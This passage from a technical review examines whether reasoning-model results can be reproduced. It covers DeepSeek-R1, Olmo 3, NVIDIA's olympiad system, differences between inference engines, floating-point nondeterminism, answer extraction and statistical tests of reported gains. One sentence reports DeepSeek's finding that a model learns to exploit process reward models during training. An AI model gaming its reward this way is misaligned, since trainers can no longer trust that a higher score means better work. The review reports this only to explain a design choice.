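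The 10% is difficult to check more precisely than that. It could mean percentage points, which would be 50 more problems solved out of 500, or a relative gain, which would be fewer. The baseline isn't named either. The accuracies appear only as curves on charts, without a table of scores or the number of runs. The description of the experiment names the scoring model and the server software but not the model that wrote the answers. The unit of compute is also unclear. The horizontal axis is described as average tokens per question, but the point below which best-of-N wins is given as 2⁴, or 16, and no solution to a competition problem fits into 16 tokens.

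The released material can fill some of these gaps. The project's Hugging Face account holds one model, Math-psa, and one dataset of 152,000 rows, which matches the paper's count after cleaning. An outsider can read the step labels, run the scoring model on new solutions and repeat the search with any model that writes answers, but can compare the results only with the shape of a published curve.

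The evidence for the reinforcement-learning part is weaker. The group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using Math-Shepherd for the rewards. On a single problem (how many divisors 196 has), the reward rose steadily and levelled off after about six hours. On MATH-500, it rose with large fluctuations. Reward here means the scoring model's rating, not the number of correct answers. The Hugging Face account contains no model trained this way. OpenR therefore showed in public code how the parts of a reasoning system could fit together, but outsiders could test only one of its trained models.

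### DeepSeek-R1: public weights, partly public training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. For reasoning tasks, its researchers rewarded the model for results that a program can check, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. They avoided process reward models for these tasks because they had found that a language model learns to exploit them during training.

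Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the training closely enough to follow it by hand. At each step the model answers 32 questions 16 times each. The GRPO algorithm compares each answer with the other 15 to the same question, giving answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely. A question that the model always or never gets right provides no signal, because all 16 answers are equal. (A second, equally weighted reward for using the required format works the same way.)

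The expanded version of the paper gives many more settings. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps. After step 8,200 the group raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Someone who retrained the model without knowing this would probably get a lower score and not know why. The paper also gives the size of the training sets, including 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning and 804,745 worked examples for supervised fine-tuning.

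The data are harder to obtain. An appendix says they are public but gives the address as "xxx", apparently a placeholder, and adds that the peer reviewers received them as an attachment. The version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, points to a GitHub repository for "the data samples used in our rejection sampling and RL prompts". That phrase could mean the whole set or a selection from it.

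DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's output, along with code for running them. That is enough to check the claims about inference-time compute. On AIME 2024, for example, Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer and 86.7% (26 of 30 questions) with a majority vote, and that at least one of 64 answers was correct for 90.0% of the questions (27 of 30). An outsider with enough hardware can test all three figures. The paper's example runs the full model on 16 high-end graphics processors.

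R1 passed through three intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and the paper's list of released weights includes none of them. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on AIME 2024, Dev1 fell to 59.0%, and Dev2 recovered to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the small dataset used at the start of Dev1's training, but outsiders can't test that explanation without the weights.

The largest gap is the unreleased training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model both versions of R1 started from. Guo and colleagues' central claim is that reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning without human-written examples. But they acknowledge that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and from a large amount of reasoning text. Without the data, outsiders can't measure how much of R1's ability V3-Base already had.

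To address this, they repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. Reinforcement learning brought its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Copying o1 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Qwen2-Math's own training data, which is not public either, may have contained other reasoning material.

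Other groups responded by writing and publishing their own versions of the missing parts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, built an open implementation of R1-Zero-style training, and the project's page, *Open Reasoner Zero*, lists source code, parameter settings, training data and weights among its releases. Hariri and colleagues describe Hugging Face's Open-R1 as a reproduction built from released reasoning traces and training code. Releases like these let researchers test whether the general method works, but they can't show whether DeepSeek's own training went as described.

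### What "open" means, and the fullest releases

Guo and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 an open-source model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), mostly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), use stricter terms in *Olmo 3*, distinguishing open-weight models from fully open ones. Developers of both kinds publish the finished model, but developers of fully open models also publish the data used along the way, so that others can study the intermediate stages. By this standard the small R1 models are open-weight, and only a few families count as fully open, among them Olmo, Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2.

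The definitions differ on data, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to do. The weights are enough to run a model, adapt it or measure its scaling curve, but not to test a claim about where its ability came from. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards all started from models whose earlier training data are hidden. If that data contained the test questions, rewarding answers at random could raise the score as much as rewarding correct ones, since training would only bring out what the model had already memorized. Fixing a badly worded prompt template can also raise the score more than the reinforcement learning does.

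Olmo 3 releases everything needed to run such an experiment on known data. It trains Olmo 3 RL-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from an Olmo base model, and removes training problems that overlap with the base model's data. Anyone can repeat the experiment because the data and the base model are both public.

NVIDIA made a different kind of broad release, centered on a system that uses large amounts of inference-time compute. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines NVIDIA's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with two versions further trained to write and check proofs. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal.

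| Item | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 | NVIDIA's olympiad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller ones | Base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero | The general model and two specialists |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not on the release list | All stages | Not on the release list |
| Pretraining data (the text for the first, longest stage) | Described only | The exact mix, and the larger pool behind it | Several named collections |
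| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Counts and "data samples" | Sets for every stage | Sets for both specialists |
| Training code | Settings and a description | Code and training logs | Code for reinforcement learning; fine-tuning follows the general model's pipeline |
| Evaluation | Prompts and settings | Code, with a tool for finding leaked test questions | The full search program and a script for the development problems |
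| Raw answers | Not on the release list | Not on the release list | The submitted proofs |

Developers can publish pretraining datasets without showing exactly what a model learned from. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists several released collections, including 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. To retrain a model, an outsider also has to know how much of each collection was used and how often parts were repeated. Ettinger and colleagues therefore publish both a data mix and a data pool for every stage of base training. The mix is the exact set of tokens used, about 6 trillion for pretraining, and the pool is the 9 trillion tokens they drew it from. They also publish a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less hardware. Public data can also come with licence conditions. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who distributes a model trained on one of NVIDIA's fine-tuning sets has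 to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

Olmo 3.1 Think is a fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In mathematics it did about as well as Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, on AIME 2024 (80.6% against 80.8%) and better on AIME 2025 (78.1% against 70.9%). On GPQA it was well behind, at 57.5% against 67.3%. The list of released items includes the evaluation code but not the model's answers behind these scores, so an outsider has to run the model before re-scoring anything. Retraining with the final recipe would also leave out part of the original work, because the group ran each stage after pretraining several times with different settings and kept the best run.

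### Checking an expensive search

NVIDIA's release shows what else matters when a claim depends on a long search. For each olympiad problem, the system first writes 384 proofs, with each of the three models answering eight different prompts 16 times. The two specialists then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments rate it complete and correct. If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the best proofs and has all three models revise them using the judges' criticisms, producing up to 192 new attempts. It repeats this for at most eight rounds. The system then uses a separate set of 48 judgments to rank the finalists and pick the proof to submit.

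Moshkov and colleagues published the program for all of this, with the prompts and the compute used. The six submitted proofs were ready after about 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours, and the whole contest run used about 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours. The larger totals are the system's actual compute budget, because the models were still working on other attempts when the successful ones appeared.

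An outsider could in principle run the search again, but Moshkov and colleagues call a full re-run expensive. They did most of their own experiments with smaller versions of the system on 30 practice problems. The contest score therefore comes from a single run that ended one point above the cutoff. A score of 28 on a second run would not contradict the first result, but it would earn a different medal.

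Re-scoring would take much less compute, but the release contains only part of what it needs. The system's own judges rated its work at roughly 32 points at the end of the contest, and so did a separate panel of models that Moshkov and colleagues used afterwards. The two points above the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of judges gave credit to proofs that earned one point each from the official graders. Since the submitted proofs are public, anyone can test whether a different scoring model would have caught those two errors. But the release omits the thousands of rejected proofs and the judgments on them, so nobody outside NVIDIA can check whether a better proof was already among the candidates, or how often the 16 judges unanimously accepted a wrong one.

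## Running the same model again: engines, settings and scoring

Anyone with a model's weights and the test questions can run the test again. Two teams with the same weights can still get different results if their software differs in how it formats the prompt, does the arithmetic, picks tokens, stops the model or searches the output for a final answer.

A question in the style of GSM8K might read, "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, keeps 6 rolls and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does the baker take in?" A prompt template first wraps the question in the markers used in the model's training, such as one for the start of the text, and often adds an instruction on how to present the answer. The inference engine then turns the prompt into tokens and generates the answer under its decoding settings. The model might write "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42, 42 × 2 = 84" before the engine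 stops it at an end marker or a length limit. An extraction rule then picks one number out of the text, and a program compares it with the correct answer, 84.

### The prompt and the engine's defaults

The order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open-weight models, placed the same five worked examples in front of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across five orderings of those examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Verma did not release the outputs or run records, so outsiders can check the book's figures, including these, only by rerunning the experiments.

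An engine can also change a prompt after the user has written it. Pape and colleagues, who surveyed how often papers name their engine, ran a controlled comparison of engines. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They ran every model in five engines and in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the reference. They kept the weights, 16-bit precision, GPU and length limits the same, used greedy decoding, sent one question at a time, applied the prompt template themselves and repeated every run with twelve seeds.

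The 16.6-point spread on GSM8K came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models trained on R1's output.

| Software | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 33.33% | 20.57% | 4.88 |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 33.84% | 25.14% | 4.74 |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 31.31% | 22.29% | 4.36 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 31.82% | 22.86% | 3.88 |
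| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 35.86% | 22.29% | 4.36 |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 27.27% | 19.43% | 4.86 |

On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, Ollama got 219 fewer right than the reference. It scored 61.87% with all twelve seeds, so someone who repeated the run using only Ollama would have seen a stable result. Ollama's answers on GPQA were also more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average. The engine therefore changed both accuracy and compute, the two quantities a scaling curve plots.

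Pape and colleagues traced much of the GSM8K gap to two defaults. Ollama puts a start-of-text marker in front of the prompt even when the user asks it not to change the prompt. The model's template already supplies that marker, so it appears twice. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse recent tokens. In its usual form, the penalty divides a token's raw score by 1.1 if the score is positive and the token has already appeared. Suppose the correct next token has a score of 20, the best alternative has 19, and only the correct token has appeared before. The correct token's score drops to 18.2, below the alternative's. This hurts arithmetic because a solution has to repeat its own numbers, as the baker's does with 48 and 42.

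| Ollama, with one change at a time | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.87% | 27.27% |
| Without the extra start marker | 69.22% | 29.29% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 73.54% | 28.79% |
| Without prompt caching | 61.41% | 30.81% |
| Transformers, for comparison | 78.47% | 33.33% |

On GSM8K, removing the marker added 7.35 points and removing the penalty added 11.67. These sum to 19.02, more than the 16.60-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Pape and colleagues do not report a score with both removed, so it is unclear whether that would close the gap completely. The evidence is clearer for LMDeploy, which also added a start marker for this model. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score from 73.54% to 78.24%, matching SGLang and llama.cpp.

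The effects depend on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama, the start marker lowered the GSM8K score by 8.34 points, while the penalty lowered it by only 1.67. Qwen3 4B has no start marker in its template, and removing the penalty did not change its score.

Some disagreement remains after these corrections. The reference and the three engines without a known hidden default (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp) agreed to within three questions on GSM8K for the DeepSeek model, but differed by five questions out of 198 on GPQA and by 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3 4B, which neither default affected, ranged from 34.81% to 38.89% on GPQA, a difference of eight questions. No engine was consistently better; Transformers had the best average rank but was the sole leader in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Model rankings were mostly stable, with one reversal on GPQA, where the DeepSeek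 model scored higher than Qwen3 4B under LMDeploy but lower under the reference.

### Why the order of addition matters

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from rounding. Computers store each value to a fixed number of significant digits, and engines usually run models in one of two 16-bit formats. FP16 keeps about three decimal digits and BF16 between two and three, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

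With so few digits, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

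A model multiplies and adds huge quantities of numbers for every token, and the GPU splits the long sums among many processors. Anything that changes how it splits them can change the last digits of the raw scores. This usually has no visible effect because one token scores far higher than the others.

The effect appears when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, greedy decoding chose "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run on the same question, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, or $e^{0.125}$, and 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The two tokens' raw scores were therefore probably one rounding step apart in the first run and equal in the second.

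Once two runs diverge, each continues from a different text, and a long reasoning trace can end up with a different method, length or answer.

Engines also break exact ties between tokens differently. PyTorch, the software library under Transformers, takes the token with the lowest identification number, while LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of its parallel processors. When Pape and colleagues gave LMDeploy PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score fell by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

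### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but not differences in rounding. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

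Horace He argues that the same prompt can give different outputs because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for large and small batches, and the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the person sending the prompt can't control. A popular alternative explanation is that a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which the sums accumulate. He objects that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives exactly the same result every time.

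He quotes the preprint by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistaken explanation. Their measurements fit either account, because they varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which change the order of addition in a predictable way. The comparison by Pape and colleagues mostly supports He's explanation. When questions were run one at a time, most combinations of engine and model gave identical scores over all twelve seeds. One exception was LMDeploy, whose tie-breaking is a real race condition that occurs after the computation He describes. Another was vLLM, whose GPQA score for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model had a standard deviation of 2.56 points.

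He's remedy is to split every sum the same way at every batch size. When a model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software might split the work into four pieces of 250 in one batch and into a different number of pieces in another. He's version always uses three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The deterministic versions were slower, although He had done little to optimise them. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds in the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang built on the same work.

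This remedy gives exact replay only on the same hardware and software versions, and an outsider often has a different GPU. To measure the effect of such differences, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in vLLM with greedy decoding. They used two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes twelve setups for each numerical format. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

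| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups | Questions with differing text | Average position of the first differing token | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 30 of 30 | 46 | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 30 of 30 | 430 | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 of 30 | none | 0 |

The paper's abstract understates the first figure by calling it "up to 9% variation in accuracy". The figure is a standard deviation, equal to almost three questions, so the gap between the best and worst setups is larger. The size of the test explains part of the variation, since the same model's standard deviation on MATH-500 was only 1.04 points. The two models without reasoning training also varied less on AIME, with standard deviations under 2 points.

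FP32 does not guarantee exact replay either. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, 24% of the DeepSeek model's answers still differed between setups. FP32 also uses twice as much memory as BF16 and takes twice as long. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16, converts each one to FP32 just before using it, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also targets the differences between types of GPU.

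Averaging over many sampled answers also makes a score easier to reproduce, though not the exact outputs. With 16 sampled answers per AIME question in BF16, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across six setups. With 64 answers it was 0.37. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many answers to anyone with enough hardware, and FP32 to anyone who reports a single greedy run.

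Changes inside one engine can have similar effects. Many requests share an opening, such as instructions or worked examples, and prompt caching (also called prefix caching) stores the computation for that opening and reuses it. Verma found that it cut the average time per query by a factor of 5 to 8 when 40 queries shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, so few users would want to switch it off. But reuse changes how the software divides up the prompt, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. Switching the program that computes attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens, can also change the output. When Verma did this in vLLM, Qwen3-8B produced different text on 52% of 256 GSM8K questions, compared with under 1% when the same program was re-run.

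### The length limit

Verma varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer, giving Qwen3-8B all 1,319 GSM8K test questions in vLLM with greedy decoding.

| Length limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 8 tokens, the model got one question right. That is barely enough to multiply 4 by 12 in the baker's question. The weights, prompts and marking rule were the same in every row, so the 93-point rise came from more answers having room to finish. Limits above 1,024 tokens did not improve accuracy. In another sweep, a limit of 4,096 raised the average answer length only from 290 tokens to 293. Both sweeps tested limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens with the same stated settings, and their scores differed by one question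 at each limit.

A token limit that suits an ordinary answer can be too low for a reasoning model. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on its reasoning and never began its final answer. Accuracy was 8.4%. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of answers that reached the limit. If that share is high, the first step is to raise the limit and rerun the test.

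### Extracting and marking the answer

Verma's other experiment applied three extraction rules to the same saved text. Qwen3-8B had answered the 1,319 questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the text | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after the marker "####", which GSM8K's own solutions use | 1,159 | 87.87% |
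| Look for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, then fall back to the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic. On the baker's question, a rule of that kind could return 48 or 42 from a solution that correctly ends in 84. The marker rule failed when the final value wasn't next to the marker. Taking the last number would give no credit to a model that ends with "84 dollars for 42 rolls". Verma did not compare the rules with human grading, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

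The length experiment also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, using the same vLLM version and a 512-token limit. The model scored 92.04%, higher than under any of the three rules. Something else in the prompt or the scoring must have differed between the two experiments, but the difference doesn't appear in the main settings of either.

Extraction errors can also make a majority vote pick the wrong answer. If a rule extracts the wrong number from the same kind of sentence every time, that number gets many votes, and more sampling does not help.

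Some multiple-choice tests skip extraction and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters. This works only if the program reads the probabilities at the position where the letter should appear. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the Qwen3 model in Verma's test scored 77.20% when it wrote its answer and 21.10% when the program read letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

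### The minimum run record

To reproduce a score, a reader needs a record of everything that could have affected it. Verma's list is similar to the one Pape and colleagues recommend. The items below are those that would have exposed the differences described above.

| What to record | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact revisions of the model and its tokenizer, and the numerical format | A different or compressed copy of the model |
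| The complete prompt as the tokens the model received | Extra start markers, or worked examples in another order |
| Engine and version, type and number of GPUs, attention program, caching and batch settings | Rounding differences |
| Every decoding setting, including those left at their defaults | A hidden repetition penalty |
| Length limit, stopping rules, tokens actually written and share of answers cut off | Unfinished answers |
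| The extraction and marking code | A rule that reads the wrong number |
| For every question: its identifier, the raw output, the extracted answer and the mark | Marking errors, and which questions changed |

The record has to include the prompt as tokens because Ollama added the second marker after the user submitted the prompt, so the text would have looked correct. It also has to include default settings because a researcher who never set a repetition penalty would have no reason to mention one. Verma also advises creating the record before the run starts and rejecting any record that identifies a model by a changeable label such as "main", whose contents may be different next month.

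This record is enough to repeat the run but not to replay it exactly. For that, Verma would add the order in which requests arrived, how the engine grouped them, the cache contents, the random number generator's state and a copy of the whole software environment. Most claims about accuracy don't need all this, but someone tracking down a bug might, because a single different token can hide the fault. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's service can't collect most of the information for either record, because the provider controls the engine.

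### Testing whether changed text changes the score

When a re-run produces different text, the score may or may not change. Verma tested this for prompt caching, using three models and five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. Each model answered every question with caching off and again with caching on. The last two columns show the questions whose mark changed, grouped by the direction of the change.

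| Model | Questions with different text | Change in accuracy | Right without caching, wrong with it | Wrong without caching, right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.10 points | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | +0.90 points | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.00 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, caching changed the text of about 469 answers in 1,000. About 15 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Accuracy barely moved because these two groups nearly cancelled out and the other 440 or so answers stayed right or stayed wrong.

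An outsider can test any change of engine, GPU or setting the same way, by running both versions on the same questions and counting the marks that switch in each direction. If the change has no real effect on accuracy, a switch is as likely to go one way as the other. A split of 15 to 14 would then be unsurprising, but one as uneven as 22 to 7 would come up less than 1% of the time. It also helps to run the unchanged version twice, to see how many marks switch when nothing has changed.

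The reassuring result for caching may not hold for long reasoning. Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers are about 300 tokens long, while an AIME trace can run to tens of thousands, which gives an early difference far more room to grow. Verma did not run this repeated test on the two attention programs, which scored 90.2% and 92.6% on one set of 256 questions. That six-question gap could be chance.

An outsider checking a claim about inference-time compute should compare token counts as well as accuracy, because two engines can match in accuracy while one produces much longer answers.

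## Deciding whether a reported gain is real

A model that samples its answers scores differently each time it is tested, even with the same software and settings. A reported gain is the difference between the new method's score and a baseline's, so chance affects both scores. The baseline can also be too low because the researchers prompted the model badly or misread its answers.

### Two sources of chance

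Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, and the ten scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or about one and a half questions. This spread comes from random variation between runs on the same questions. Chance also enters through the choice of questions. If the exam had contained 30 other questions of the same general difficulty, some would have suited the model better and some worse, and its average score would have been different, even over a thousand runs.

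Suppose the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and attempts each of $n$ questions $R$ times. The variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{w}{nR},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ from question to question and $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the runs. Only the run term contains $R$, so extra runs cannot reduce the uncertainty from the questions. Extra questions reduce both.

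For a single run, the variance from the run and the variance from the choice of questions add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average score. At 28.7% on 30 questions, that gives a standard deviation of 8.26 points. The runs account for 4.8 points. Because variances add, the choice of questions accounts for $\sqrt{8.26^2 - 4.8^2} \approx 6.7$ points.

| Runs | Uncertainty from the runs | Uncertainty from the choice of questions | Both |
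|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The values in the run column shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. The entries for 10 and 100 runs are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, while the standard deviation of 4.8 measures how much single runs vary.

Whether the 6.7 points matter depends on the claim. Only the run uncertainty applies to the claim that a model scores 28.7% on AIME 2024, because that claim is about those 30 questions. A claim that the model has become better at contest mathematics needs the last column. The same model scored 84.9% on MATH-500, where both sources of uncertainty together come to only 1.6 points for a single run.

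### Comparing two systems question by question

Most gains compare two systems on the same questions. This removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because a question that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. To take advantage of it, a checker computes the difference $d_i$ between the two systems' success rates on each question and then the standard error of the average difference:

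$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose an old system gets 400 of 500 questions right and a new one gets 420. If a checker treats the two scores as independent, the four-point gain has a standard error of 2.4 points, and chance could easily explain it. But if the question-by-question marks show that 40 questions went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the standard error is 1.5 points, and a split at least that uneven would come up by chance less than 2% of the time. McNemar's test compares the number of marks that switch in each direction, which Verma's caching data made it possible to count.

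With one run of each system on a 30-question exam, a gain must be at least six questions, or 20 percentage points, to pass the same test at the usual 5% threshold. Even if every switched mark favors the new system, a split of 5 to 0 has a 6% chance of arising by luck, and a split of 6 to 0 has a 3% chance. Muennighoff and colleagues' "Wait" method gained two questions on AIME 2024, which could be a real effect or luck.

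Pairing can also help test the 2.8-point gain that Hariri and colleagues' Qwen model got from majority voting on 120 questions. The choice of questions makes the vote's score, taken alone, uncertain by 3.8 points. But voting could change the result on only 58 of the questions, and anyone can use the released answers to calculate whether the gain on those 58 is larger than chance would produce.

If the gain comes from training, the training run also adds chance variation, because repeating the same recipe with another seed gives a different model. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared two ways of selecting training problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on the selected problems solved a net 38 more questions than one trained on a random selection (p = 0.00033). The paper presents this as a finding about one pair of runs and analyses the variation between seeds separately. *Probe with Participation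 Trophies* (2026) likewise notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs. The same problem arose earlier in research on game-playing programs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed once researchers accounted for the variation between runs.

Averaging in the wrong order can hide the variation between tasks. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) used 40 tasks and three seeds for each condition, averaged the three seeds on each task, and compared the 40 pairs. Averaging the 40 tasks first and comparing three pairs of seed averages would have removed the variation between tasks and made the intervals misleadingly narrow. On one benchmark, the paper's method gave a difference of −0.76 with a 95% interval from −9.40 to 7.86, which is too wide to show either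 that the two conditions differ or that they perform equally well.

One run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, defends a single-seed measurement of a technique for speeding up text generation on the grounds that the result varied little from prompt to prompt. The guide does not apply this exception to gains from training.

### Twenty runs of nine models

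To see how much scores vary between runs, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine open-weight reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Six had 1.5 billion parameters: the DeepSeek model above and five models that other groups had made by training it further with reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR, II-Thought and three versions of Open-RS). The other three had 7 billion. They tested the models on AIME 2024, the 40 questions of the AMC 2023 contest, and MATH-500.

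Scores differed by up to 15 points between seeds on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023. The paper's text calls this spread a "standard deviation" of 5 to 15 points, but 15 can't be right for AIME. If answers to the 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 9.1 points, and it reaches that only when every question has a 50% chance of being answered correctly. The paper's later results give standard deviations of 8.9 points or less on AIME 2024. The 15 points are plausible as the gap between the best and worst runs, which are typically almost four standard deviations apart in a set of 20.

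The study recommends at least ten runs on small tests, because the variation in the average fell sharply by then. No threshold exists at ten, though. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the standard error is 3.4 after two runs, 2.1 after five, 1.5 after ten and 0.6 after 64, the number DeepSeek used. The number needed depends on the size of the gain. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a gain of $g$ points four times out of five takes about

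$$R = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

runs of each model. With $s = 5$, a gain of 8 points needs about 6 runs, a gain of 5 needs 16 and a gain of 3 needs 44. Published practice varied widely: among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the number of runs behind the reported AIME score ranged from 1 to 64.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore advise choosing the best settings for each model separately. This is fairer than using one model's settings for another, but the settings need to be chosen on different questions from those used for the reported score. They tried eleven temperatures, and even if temperature had no effect, the best of eleven ten-run averages would beat a typical one by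 about 2.4 points through luck.

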